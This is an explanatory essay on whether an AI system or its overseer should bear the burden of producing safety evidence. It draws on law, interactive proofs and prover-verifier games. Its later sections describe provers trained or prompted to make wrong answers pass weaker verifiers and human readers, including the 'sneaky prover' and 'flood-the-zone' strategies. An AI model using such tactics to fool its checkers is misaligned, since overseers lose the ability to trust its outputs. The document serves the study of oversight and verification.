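# Who bears the burden of producing safety evidence: the AI system or its overseer

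## What it means to carry the burden of evidence

The burden of producing safety evidence is the duty to give grounds for accepting or rejecting an AI system's work. If the party with this duty produces nothing, the decision goes against it. In some arrangements the duty falls on the system, which must support its output with evidence that a weaker party can check. In others it falls on the overseer, who must find a fault or let the output through. The idea comes from the law of evidence, and it matters for AI because these systems now produce more work than people have time to read.

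Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks with little or no supervision, submits a change that rewrites how a payment system handles refunds. The change runs to 30,000 lines across several hundred files, and the three engineers who must approve it have two days, so none of them can read it in full. It may contain a fault that pays certain refunds twice. The engineers must decide whether to merge the change into the live code without knowing if the fault is there.

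The refund change is invented, but situations like it are common. In *Minions*, a post about its in-house agents, the payments company Stripe reported that they produced over a thousand merged changes a week. People reviewed the changes but wrote none of the code. The second part of the series raised the figure to 1,300. At Meta, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the lines of code in each human-submitted change had risen by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer had risen by 51%, which they attributed mostly to AI agents, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, consider line-by-line review fundamentally incompatible with AI-generated code at this scale in *From Code Review to Code Critique*.

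People do not agree on what should replace it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) notes two opposite policies. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and from the Debian operating system project require human review of every change.

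### Production and persuasion

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two things, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced, and the burden of production determines which party must present evidence at a given point. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, describes the burden of production as determining who loses if little or no evidence is presented.

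*Schaffer* shows that the burden of persuasion can decide a case. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged his school district's education plan for him. The hearing judge found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district bore the burden. The hearing judge reconsidered, found the evidence exactly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court placed the burden on the party seeking relief, here the parents, but observed that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

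A burden of persuasion presupposes evidence to weigh. For the refund change there may be none, because no one has read the code or shown that it balances the accounts. The burden of production therefore comes first. It determines who must gather the evidence and what follows if nobody does. The strength of the evidence still matters, and designs for overseeing AI express it as an error rate. In court, the burden of production is fairly easy to meet. According to the treatise quoted in the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, a party meets it with enough evidence to give a rational basis for a favourable finding, after the judge has drawn every reasonable inference in that party's favour. A check on an AI system's output often meets both burdens at once, because the output only has to pass the check to be accepted.

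An old argument places the burden on the side that knows more. The parents in *Schaffer* cited the principle that a litigant should not have to establish facts peculiarly within an opponent's knowledge. By that principle, the coding agent would bear the burden for the refund change, because it planned the work and ran the intermediate tests. The Court was not persuaded, partly because the parents could inspect all the school's records on their son and obtain an independent evaluation. Engineers with the agent's complete logs and a good outside tester would be in a similar position, so the argument for placing the burden on the agent would be somewhat weaker.

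Missing evidence can itself be informative. In *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, Solum (1994) imagines that a servant sees a son read his mother's will and then burn it. A court may infer that the will favoured his brother. Solum contrasts this with a company that routinely shreds its files every two years. The shredding reveals nothing about what the files contained, but a court could still presume that they were unfavourable and make the company prove its case without them. Deleted agent logs could resemble either case. An overseer can treat missing logs as a reason for refusal without first showing that anyone meant to hide something.

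### Three parties and the terms for them

The running example has three parties, though in discussions of AI oversight they are often described as just "the AI side" and "the human side". The first is the AI system that wrote the change. The second is the company that built the system, which has employees, customers and a reputation of its own. The third is the overseer, who decides whether to rely on the output. The overseer may be an engineer at the payment firm, a weaker AI model working for that engineer, or an outside auditor. A company can be honestly mistaken about its own system. It can also oversee the system in its own offices while owing evidence to an auditor.

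In practice, these roles overlap. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said that their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Meta built both the agents that Adams and colleagues describe and the automated reviewer that can approve the agents' changes with no human involved. Such a reviewer may work well, but its approval is weaker evidence if it misses the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. Adding a model on the overseer's side also does not reliably reduce the overseer's burden. Among the 2,590 developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed at a large software company, those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty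 in keeping up.

The names for the roles in a check come from computer science. The *prover* is the capable but untrusted party that makes a claim and offers evidence for it. In the example, the coding agent is the prover, and it claims that the new code handles refunds correctly. The *verifier* is the weaker, trusted party that checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim. A *judge* is a person or weaker model that decides whether to accept an output, or which side has won a debate. Evidence is *checkable* if the verifier can test it without trusting whoever supplied it. A test suite that the engineers can run themselves is checkable evidence about the cases it covers, but the agent's assurance that it was careful is not checkable.

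A check is *complete* if the verifier accepts true claims that the prover argues honestly. It is *sound* if the verifier rejects false claims, except with small probability, however the prover argues them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) quantifies both properties for a person who questions a language model. A review meets the paper's standard if it accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ, and accepts a false claim with probability at most δ whatever strategy the model uses. A check that catches 95% of ordinary mistakes can therefore still be unsound if a prover can search for and find the other 5%.

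The two properties conflict because each additional question makes the verifier more likely to reject both false claims and true ones. Suppose that each question exposes a false claim half the time, and that a true claim survives each question with probability 0.97, since the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. The verifier accepts a claim only if all the answers pass. With five questions, it accepts a false claim about 3% of the time and a true one about 86% of the time. With ten, it accepts a false claim about once in a thousand attempts, but rejects a true one more than a quarter of the time.

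The last term is the *default rule*, which determines what happens to an output when nobody has produced convincing evidence about it. Under the default rule in Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the person rejects the claim if they use up a fixed number of questions before enough checks have passed.

### A thousand changes under two rules

Suppose the agent submits 1,000 changes like the refund rewrite, and 20 of them are flawed. Under Rule A, the engineers accept a change unless they find a flaw. They catch 60% of the flawed changes and never flag a good one. Under Rule B, they refuse a change unless the agent supplies evidence that passes a check. The agent's evidence passes for 85% of the good changes and 5% of the flawed ones.

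| | Rule A: accept unless the search finds a flaw | Rule B: refuse unless evidence passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes that pass | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Good changes blocked | 0 of 980 | 147 of 980 |
| Flawed share of the changes that pass | 8 of 988 (0.8%) | 1 of 834 (0.1%) |
| Result if nobody produces any evidence | All 1,000 pass, 20 of them flawed | None pass |

Both rules lead to mistakes, and who bears the burden determines which kind. Under Rule A, every mistake lets a flawed change into the live system, while under Rule B, nearly every mistake keeps a good change out. The bottom row shows what each rule does by default when no one produces evidence. If the engineers are too busy to search for flaws, Rule A approves every change, and if the agent cannot support its work, Rule B blocks every change.

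Moving from Rule A to Rule B stops 7 more flawed changes and blocks 147 good ones, or 21 good changes for each flaw. Rule B is therefore worth its price if a flawed change in the live system costs more than 21 times as much as the loss of a good one. In general, let *p* be the flawed share of outputs, *d* the share of flaws that the search finds, *e* the share of flawed outputs that fool the checker and *c* the share of good outputs that the system can support. Provided that *d* + *e* is below 1, the break-even ratio is

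(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / *p*(1 − *d* − *e*).

A ratio of 21 is easy to exceed for a payment system that might send out thousands of duplicate refunds, but probably not for the colour of a button on an internal web page.

The ratio depends heavily on the flawed share. It would be about 214 if only 2 changes in 1,000 were flawed, and below 2 if 200 were. An overseer rarely knows this share for a new system. Solum distinguishes *risk*, where one can assign probabilities to the outcomes, from *ignorance*, where one cannot. Under risk, it makes sense to choose the rule with the lower expected loss. Under ignorance, a person may guard against the worst case or gamble on the best, and Solum finds no conclusive argument for either as a general policy. So the case for Rule B with an unfamiliar system depends partly on a judgment of how bad the worst case is, which a better estimate of the average would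 not replace.

The example makes Rule A look better in one respect than it would in practice, because real searches raise false alarms. Adams and colleagues describe a model that scores changes by risk, and they give an example setting that flags 10% of all changes and catches 60% of those that go on to cause incidents. At that setting, it would flag 100 of the 1,000 changes, 12 of them flawed and 88 good. If the engineers refused every flagged change, Rule B would block only 59 more good changes than Rule A, and the break-even ratio would drop from 21 to about 8.

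If the engineers' search were better, finding 95% of flaws with no false alarms, Rule A would let through only one flawed change and block no sound ones, so there would be no reason to prefer Rule B. Where the burden lies determines the kind of error, but the number of errors depends on the quality of the search and the evidence. The table also assumes that the agent submits the same work under either rule. Kaplow's models of law enforcement drop that sort of assumption. In them, people who expect mistaken penalties give up some harmless acts along with the harmful ones.

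### Who produces the evidence, and what happens without it

Regulators have long used both defaults. The European Union's main law on chemicals is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). Under Article 5, titled "No data, no market", a company may not make or sell a substance that it has not registered, with some exceptions. In the United States, the maker of a drug must prove that it is safe and effective before selling it. The maker of a dietary supplement is responsible for its safety but doesn't need this approval, and the Food and Drug Administration must show that the product is unsafe before restricting it.

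The party that has to produce the evidence is not always the party that loses if none is produced. Where a project requires human review, as Debian does, the reviewer has to produce the evidence, but the author's change stays out if the reviewer never gets to it. Meta's automated reviewer has a third kind of default. It approves a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a category Meta considers safe, and it sends riskier changes to a person. Under such a rule the 147 good changes would wait in a queue, which is a smaller loss than refusal but uses up the reviewers' scarce time. Adams and colleagues report that production incidents were one-fiftieth as frequent among the changes that went through this system as among the rest. Much of that gap may reflect selection, since the system takes only changes that already look low-risk.

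The main designs for overseeing AI can be classified by the same two questions. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The AI system is the prover and must produce the evidence, and the verifier rejects any claim that lacks it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here too approval is refused by default, but the company must produce the evidence. In an audit, the overseer searches the model for problems, and the model usually goes ahead if none are found. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Each must produce the evidence against the other's claims, and a claim normally stands if the opponent doesn't challenge it.

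## Proofs that one untrusted system gives to a weak checker

The burden on an AI system is heaviest when the overseer rejects every claim that lacks a checkable proof. The simplest such proof is a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check. For example, a prover might claim that a logical formula with 300 true-or-false variables can be satisfied, meaning that some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. An exhaustive search would cover 2³⁰⁰ assignments, a number with 91 digits. But a prover that has found a satisfying assignment can send it to the verifier, who substitutes the 300 values and checks whether the formula is true. The prover's honesty doesn't matter, because a wrong assignment fails the check.

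Formal mathematical proofs work the same way. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write out a theorem and its proof, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Finding the proof may take years, but the program only has to go through the steps.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied the idea to software. A host, such as the core of an operating system, wants to run a program from a supplier it does not trust. The host publishes a safety policy that lists the operations it allows and the conditions for each. The supplier derives a logical formula from the program. If the formula can be proved, the program obeys the policy. The supplier then proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program. The host derives the formula itself, checks that the proof is valid for it, and if so runs the program without further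 checks.

The supplier does most of the work. Finding the proof may take a long computation or human help, but the supplier has to find it only once, and the host can check it quickly. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it still passes, the altered program is also safe. The host therefore doesn't need a signature or need to know who wrote the program, but it does have to trust its own checker and policy. For the refund change, the coding agent would attach a proof that no refund goes out twice, and the three engineers would run a checker instead of reading 30,000 lines.

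### Questions that the prover cannot foresee

A satisfying assignment shows that something exists, but safety claims are often that something doesn't exist, such as an input that makes the code pay a refund twice. For many such claims, nobody knows how to write a proof short enough for the verifier to read. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof*, in which the verifier also asks the prover questions, some of them chosen at random. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and even a prover with unlimited computing power is unlikely to convince it of a false one.

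The *sum-check protocol* replaces an enormous calculation with a few random questions. It first turns logic into arithmetic, using 1 for true, 0 for false, the product xy for "x and y", and 1 − x for "not x". A formula then becomes a polynomial that equals 1 on the inputs that make the formula true and 0 on the others, so its sum over all inputs counts the true cases. If the formula describes the inputs on which a program misbehaves, claiming that the program never misbehaves means claiming that this sum is 0. With 300 variables, the sum has 2³⁰⁰ terms, far too many for the verifier to add up.

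A two-variable polynomial is enough to show the method. Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + 1, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The values of g at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the true sum is 9. An honest exchange runs as follows.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 9. It adds up g over x₂ only, leaves the first variable open as X, and sends the result, 5X + 2.
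2. The verifier checks that the values of 5X + 2 at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum: 2 + 7 = 9. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and works out that 5X + 2 equals 27 there.
3. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 27. It sends 5X + 11, which is g with 5 in place of x₁.
4. The verifier checks that 11 + 16 = 27, picks another random number, say 7, and finds that 5X + 11 equals 46 there.
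5. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 35 + 10 + 1 = 46 for itself. The two numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose that the prover claims a sum of 10. The values of 5X + 2 at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 6X + 2, whose values are 2 and 8. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, and these two agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover can answer truthfully from then on and escape detection. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 32 where the true value is 27, and the prover must defend 32 with another false line. That line can also agree with the true one, 5X + 11, at no more than one number. If the verifier picks a number where the lines differ in both rounds, its own calculation of g exposes the lie. Each pick has at most a 1/101 chance of being a number where the lines agree, so the prover escapes with probability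 at most 2/101, or about 2%.

The prover must send its line before it learns the verifier's pick. A prover that knew the first pick would be 5 could send 61X + 25. Its values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 86, which add up to 111, or 10 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 27, the same as in the honest exchange. The verifier must also reject anything other than a straight line, since a more complicated curve could agree with the true line at more points. With a prime near 2⁶¹ in place of 101, the chance that a false claim escapes detection falls below one in a billion billion. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms in the sum but adds only one round to the exchange.

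Building on this method, Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. This means that the problems with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes (PSPACE). Several provers that cannot communicate with one another can prove even more. Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited time, which no AI system has. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later built *doubly efficient* proofs for a narrower range of problems, in which the honest prover needs only a feasible amount of time and the verifier needs little more than the time it takes to read the input.

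### Tasks that depend on human judgment

Sum-check requires a claim that can be written as a polynomial, and much of what people ask of AI systems can't be written that way. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract, in which a passage is correct if a competent person would judge it correct. Computer scientists model this judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but whose workings are hidden. The task becomes a computation that queries the oracle and combines the answers. A proof method *relativizes* if it still works when the prover, the verifier and the computation can all query an oracle.

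The proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and the worked example shows why. The inputs to g were originally 0s and 1s, but the verifier's last step was to compute g(5, 7), which it could do because it had the formula for g. Suppose instead that g depended on a lawyer's opinion, with x₁ = 1 if the contract included a certain clause and x₁ = 0 if it did not. No contract corresponds to x₁ = 5, so the lawyer could not supply the value the verifier needs.

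No method can remove this obstacle in general. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied computations that consult a random oracle, whose answers follow no pattern. They proved that for some computations of *t* steps, the verifier must consult the oracle roughly *t* times, about as often as if it had run the computation itself. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and even if it only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

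Suppose a computation collects 1,000 yes-or-no answers and reports whether the number of yeses is even. A prover can reverse the result by misreporting a single answer. A verifier that repeats 10 of the questions has a 1% chance of finding the false answer, and the other answers don't indicate which one it is.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, whom Chen and colleagues quote, hold that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. That seems right where people define what counts as correct, but less so for a task such as the refund change, where engineers may be able to state part of what they want as a formula. Debate, which adds a second prover to argue the other side, is one way to restore relativization. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. Chen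 and colleagues doubted that two AI systems would be evenly matched and one of them truthful, so they looked for conditions under which a single prover is enough.

### Spot checks for tasks that tolerate errors

The first condition is *robustness*. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. Checking whether the number of yeses is even is not robust, because changing a single answer changes the result. Deciding whether most of 10,000 readers liked a text is robust if 80% of them did, because changing 100 answers cannot bring the share below half.

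In the simplest protocol that Chen and colleagues built for this case, the prover runs the whole computation and lists every question it asks the oracle, along with the answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change an entry later without detection. It then proves, by an established cryptographic method, that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. To test whether the answers are genuine, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects the claim if any answer differs.

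With ε = 1%, the verifier makes 200 spot checks, whether the list has 10,000 entries or a million. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the probability that all 200 checks miss them is at most 13.4%, or 0.7% with 500 checks. If no more than 1% are false, the result is still correct, by the definition of robustness, so the verifier doesn't have to find every false answer.

This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power, since one with unlimited power could forge the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any prover. It takes more rounds, and it needs more spot checks if later questions depend on earlier answers.

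It is much less clear how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that human judgment is already error-prone, so a result that a few different answers could overturn would not mean much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority view. But their own contract example is a difficult case, because if every passage has to be correct, one false answer in 10,000 can make a bad contract look good.

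Asking more people would not solve this. With five readers for each of 10,000 passages there are 50,000 answers, but the prover can hide a bad passage by falsifying three of the five answers about it. The computation is therefore robust to only two changes in 50,000, and the formula 2/ε gives 50,000 spot checks, as many as there are answers. Majority voting protects against honest mistakes scattered across the contract, but not against a prover that falsifies most of the answers about one passage. The refund change has the same problem, since a single faulty path through the code is enough to pay customers twice. The protocol suits claims about overall quality better than claims that nothing is wrong anywhere.

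Their second condition concerns the oracle rather than the computation. If a low-degree polynomial can represent the oracle's answers, the verifier needs to consult the oracle only once. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions to the oracle and another that encodes the answers. The verifier then tests whether the two match at a random point. As in sum-check, different low-degree polynomials agree at so few points that a false one almost certainly fails.

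Chen and colleagues point out that a standard technique can extend any database, even the web, to a polynomial of this kind. Someone the verifier trusts would still have to compute its value at the random point, and that value generally depends on every entry in the database. Nobody has such a polynomial for human judgment.

Chen and colleagues leave to future work both testing the protocols on real tasks and finding out which oversight tasks are robust. They assume that the verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the means to run it. The engineers would therefore have to write down a complete procedure for reviewing the refund change, including every question they would put to a person. They could not write such a procedure for a task that nobody knows how to do.

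### Models that prove their own answers

For tasks that do have a classical proof system, a model has to learn to produce the proofs. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that it is correct. A model's accuracy is an average over many inputs, so a user can't tell from 99% accuracy whether a particular answer is wrong. The verification program's soundness, in contrast, holds for every input and against every model, including models that were not trained honestly.

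Their experiments used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 60, it is 12. The model can prove this by supplying the multipliers −2 and 3, because −2 × 84 + 3 × 60 = 12. The verifier checks that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. A model that answered 6 could not pass, because no whole-number multipliers for 84 and 60 give 6.

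When Amit and colleagues trained a model on examples of accepted proofs, it gave the correct answer 98.8% of the time but proved it only 60.3% of the time, so the verifier would have refused about 39% of the correct answers. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples raised the proved share to 96.7%, with 98.6% of answers correct. This greatly improved completeness, but soundness did not depend on the training. If unproved work is refused by default, better training therefore lets more good work through, but the amount of bad work that gets through depends only on the verifier.

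Computing a greatest common divisor is a far smaller task than the refund change, and mathematicians have long known how to certify the result. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that self-proving models rely on a hand-designed verifier. No such verifier exists for most work that people give to AI systems, which is one reason to try training one.

### Verifiers who make mistakes

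A computer can carry out a prescribed check almost without error, but a tired engineer comparing records may make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues designed their model of a person questioning an AI system around such mistakes. In their main example, a language model has generated a conference schedule and a statement that it contains no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

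If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement on the list fails. With 100 requirements, a random draw picks a failing one with probability at least 1/100, whatever the model replies. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, a bad schedule passes a round with probability at most 1 − 0.9/100, or 0.991. The organiser starts a score at 1, divides it by 0.991 after each passed check, and rejects the schedule if any check fails. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organiser accepts only when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

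Each passed check adds very little under this rule. After 20 checks the score is about 1.2, and reaching a score of 20 takes 332 checks. An organiser with time for 20 checks would therefore reject every schedule. More time would not help much, because a good schedule would have to pass 332 comparisons by a person who gets one in ten wrong. Requiring evidence can therefore amount to a ban if the available checks are weak.

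A person can check a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of 0s and 1s and comparing the results. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared five such tests with one full multiplication, given the same total effort. Under their assumptions about human error, the five tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. For the full multiplication, the figures are 6.2% and 93.8%, because a slip in the long calculation can hide the error. If the targets are at most 5% and at least 90%, only the five tests meet both. But this result depends on the assumed error rates, and the full multiplication also met both targets when Zhang and colleagues halved its assumed difficulty.

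They ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, and did not test people. The simulations show what can happen when the verifier has no prescribed checks with known error rates. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 questioned its larger model Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 67% of the correct initial answers without revision and 15% of the wrong ones. On harder questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted a larger share of the wrong answers (32%) than of the correct ones (25%), perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to question the difficult parts.

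Sonnet was also instructed to defend wrong answers to the science questions, and Haiku accepted 12 of 198. Haiku accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference is small enough to be chance. These results cover only two ways of lying, whereas soundness requires a limit on how often the checker accepts wrong answers, whichever way the other system lies.

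### The gap between the claim and the proof

Even a perfect check establishes only the statement that the prover proved, which may differ from what the overseer wanted to know. This difference is the *specification gap*, and it appears in Necula's main example, a function that adds up the numbers in a list. His safety policy requires the function to read only permitted parts of memory and, if it finishes, to return a whole number. The policy protects the host from damage, as intended, but it does not ensure that the sum is right. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy it, and so would one that never finished.

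Mathematics has the same problem, although its statements are usually much more precise. The invariant subspace problem, for example, is whether every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a generalisation of ordinary space) maps some smaller subspace, other than the single point at the origin, into itself. Suppose an AI system submits a formal proof that the answer is no, and the proof passes a computer checker.

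The proof could still be valid but irrelevant to the famous problem if its formal statement left out the word "infinite-dimensional". A one-dimensional space is a line, and its only subspaces are the origin and the line itself, so any transformation of it would count as a counterexample. A checker would then accept a proof a few lines long. No proof checker can detect such an omission, because it has only the formal statement to work from. A mathematician has to read the statement and confirm that it means what people intended.

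Reading a statement is much less work than reading its proof, so the prover still carries most of the burden. But for software, the right statement can be hard to find. The engineers might ask the agent to prove that the system never pays the same refund number twice. If the new code assigns a new refund number whenever it retries a payment that timed out, the proof can be valid even though the customer receives the money twice. A better specification would identify a refund by the purchase and the amount owed, but it would then have to allow for a customer who returns two identical items on different days. The agent could propose a specification, but the engineers would have to examine it closely because the agent could choose one that is easy to prove.

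## Training a model to give answers that can be checked

A *prover-verifier game* replaces the hand-designed checker with a verifier that learns. Two neural networks train together, one to produce convincing evidence and the other to tell good evidence from bad. If the training succeeds, the verifier learns a checking rule that nobody had to write down. But researchers then have to test whether the verifier is sound, and their tests cover only the provers they have tried.

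### Why the verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game, in which the two players have different goals. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and oppose each other when it is no.

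In one test, a verifier had to decide whether a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, and a prover told it where to look. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the position of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier learned to inspect the patch and reject the lookalikes.

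Whether training can be expected to end this way depends on which player settles its strategy first. Suppose that the prover commits first and that half the grids contain a blue plus. If the prover's messages let the verifier tell the grids apart, the verifier will say no to half of them, and the prover's loss is high whenever the verifier confidently says no. If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 99% for grids with a blue plus and 1% for the rest, the prover's average loss is about 2.3. If the messages carry no information, a verifier that can't solve the problem alone has to give "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's loss is only about 0.7. The prover therefore does best by sending useless messages. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of hiding the truth among noise.

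Now suppose the verifier commits first to answering yes only if it finds a blue plus at the position it receives. The prover's best reply is to send the true position, and if the grid has no blue plus, nothing the prover sends will get a yes. Anil and colleagues proved that with this order of moves, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound arrangements. The verifier must choose its rule before it sees the grid. Otherwise it could choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever was right for that grid, and never learn to check anything.

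If both players choose their strategies at the same time, the good arrangement is still an equilibrium, but so are some bad ones. In one of these, the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends useless ones, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Anil and colleagues trained their networks on this version anyway because it is easier to compute, then tested the verifier by freezing it and continuing to optimise the prover against it. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim, whereas one trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted all of them.

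Hammond and Adam-Day show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the theorem depends on restrictions, such as a prover that sends only one message and always sends the same one for the same input. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium may be unsound, and a sound arrangement may not be an equilibrium. Their own version restores the match between verifier-first equilibria and valid proof systems by allowing several rounds of questions and scoring the players on their worst case instead of their average. Ordinary training, however, minimises average loss over examples, which can be low even if the prover always convinces the verifier of a false claim on a few inputs.

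### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to large language models. They studied *legibility*, meaning how easily a limited reader can tell whether a solution is correct. They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

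Their remedy is to train in rounds, with one large model playing two roles. The prompt tells it to be either a *helpful* prover, which should solve the problem correctly, or a *sneaky* prover, which should write a wrong solution that looks right. The verifier is a much smaller model, with a thousandth of the prover's computing power in the main run.

1. The verifier starts from its original state and trains on pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong, until it tends to give the correct one the higher score. An answer key shows which is which.
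2. The prover also starts from its original state and trains on a separate set of problems. It receives a role at random, writes several solutions, and earns a reward that depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer is correct.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, in equal numbers of correct and wrong ones, and the next round begins.

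In the theory behind the loop, a solution that fits the prover's assigned role always earns a higher reward than one that doesn't, however convincing the latter is. Among solutions that fit the role, more convincing ones earn more. The helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a persuasive mistake, nor does the sneaky prover from an accidentally correct answer.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that under these conditions a verifier-first equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. The proof of soundness is by contradiction. At an equilibrium, the verifier makes no mistakes about the solutions that the two provers send. If it still gave some credit to a different wrong solution, the sneaky prover could increase its reward by switching to that solution, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. The proof lets the provers use any fixed rule for turning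 problems into solutions. Real networks are more limited, and training them is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

The reward that worked best breaks the first condition, because it gives a flat penalty to any solution with a below-average verifier score, even one that fits the prover's role. A reward that met both conditions did worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under that reward the helpful and sneaky provers quickly drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise a style without learning to find errors.

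Over the rounds of training, the sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot. One early solution was a rambling discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a late one, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. The solution has no other errors.

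The verifier also improved. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against it, using three rewards. After the first round, none of them could fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three could still fool a verifier ten times smaller until the fifth round. Training became unstable with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. Poorly tuned settings might also explain these two failures.

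### Readers with 45 seconds, and the legibility tax

The training used a small model in place of the people who will read the solutions, so Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions legible to the model were also legible to people. They collected almost 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors, who again had 45 seconds per solution. As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because the training had used no human judgments of legibility.

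The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. People seemed to get worse at spotting its errors from round to round, but this comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If the result holds, the training loop also produces a model that is good at fooling people. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that prover-verifier training involves teaching a powerful model to mislead a weaker one. Kirchner and colleagues use a single network with different prompts for the two provers, so a company that released the helpful prover would also release the sneaky one.

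Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have mainly used these games for training. Once the model is in use, a person may read its answers without a verifier checking them first. Legible answers are easier for that person to check, but someone still has to decide what happens by default when the reader can't follow an answer.

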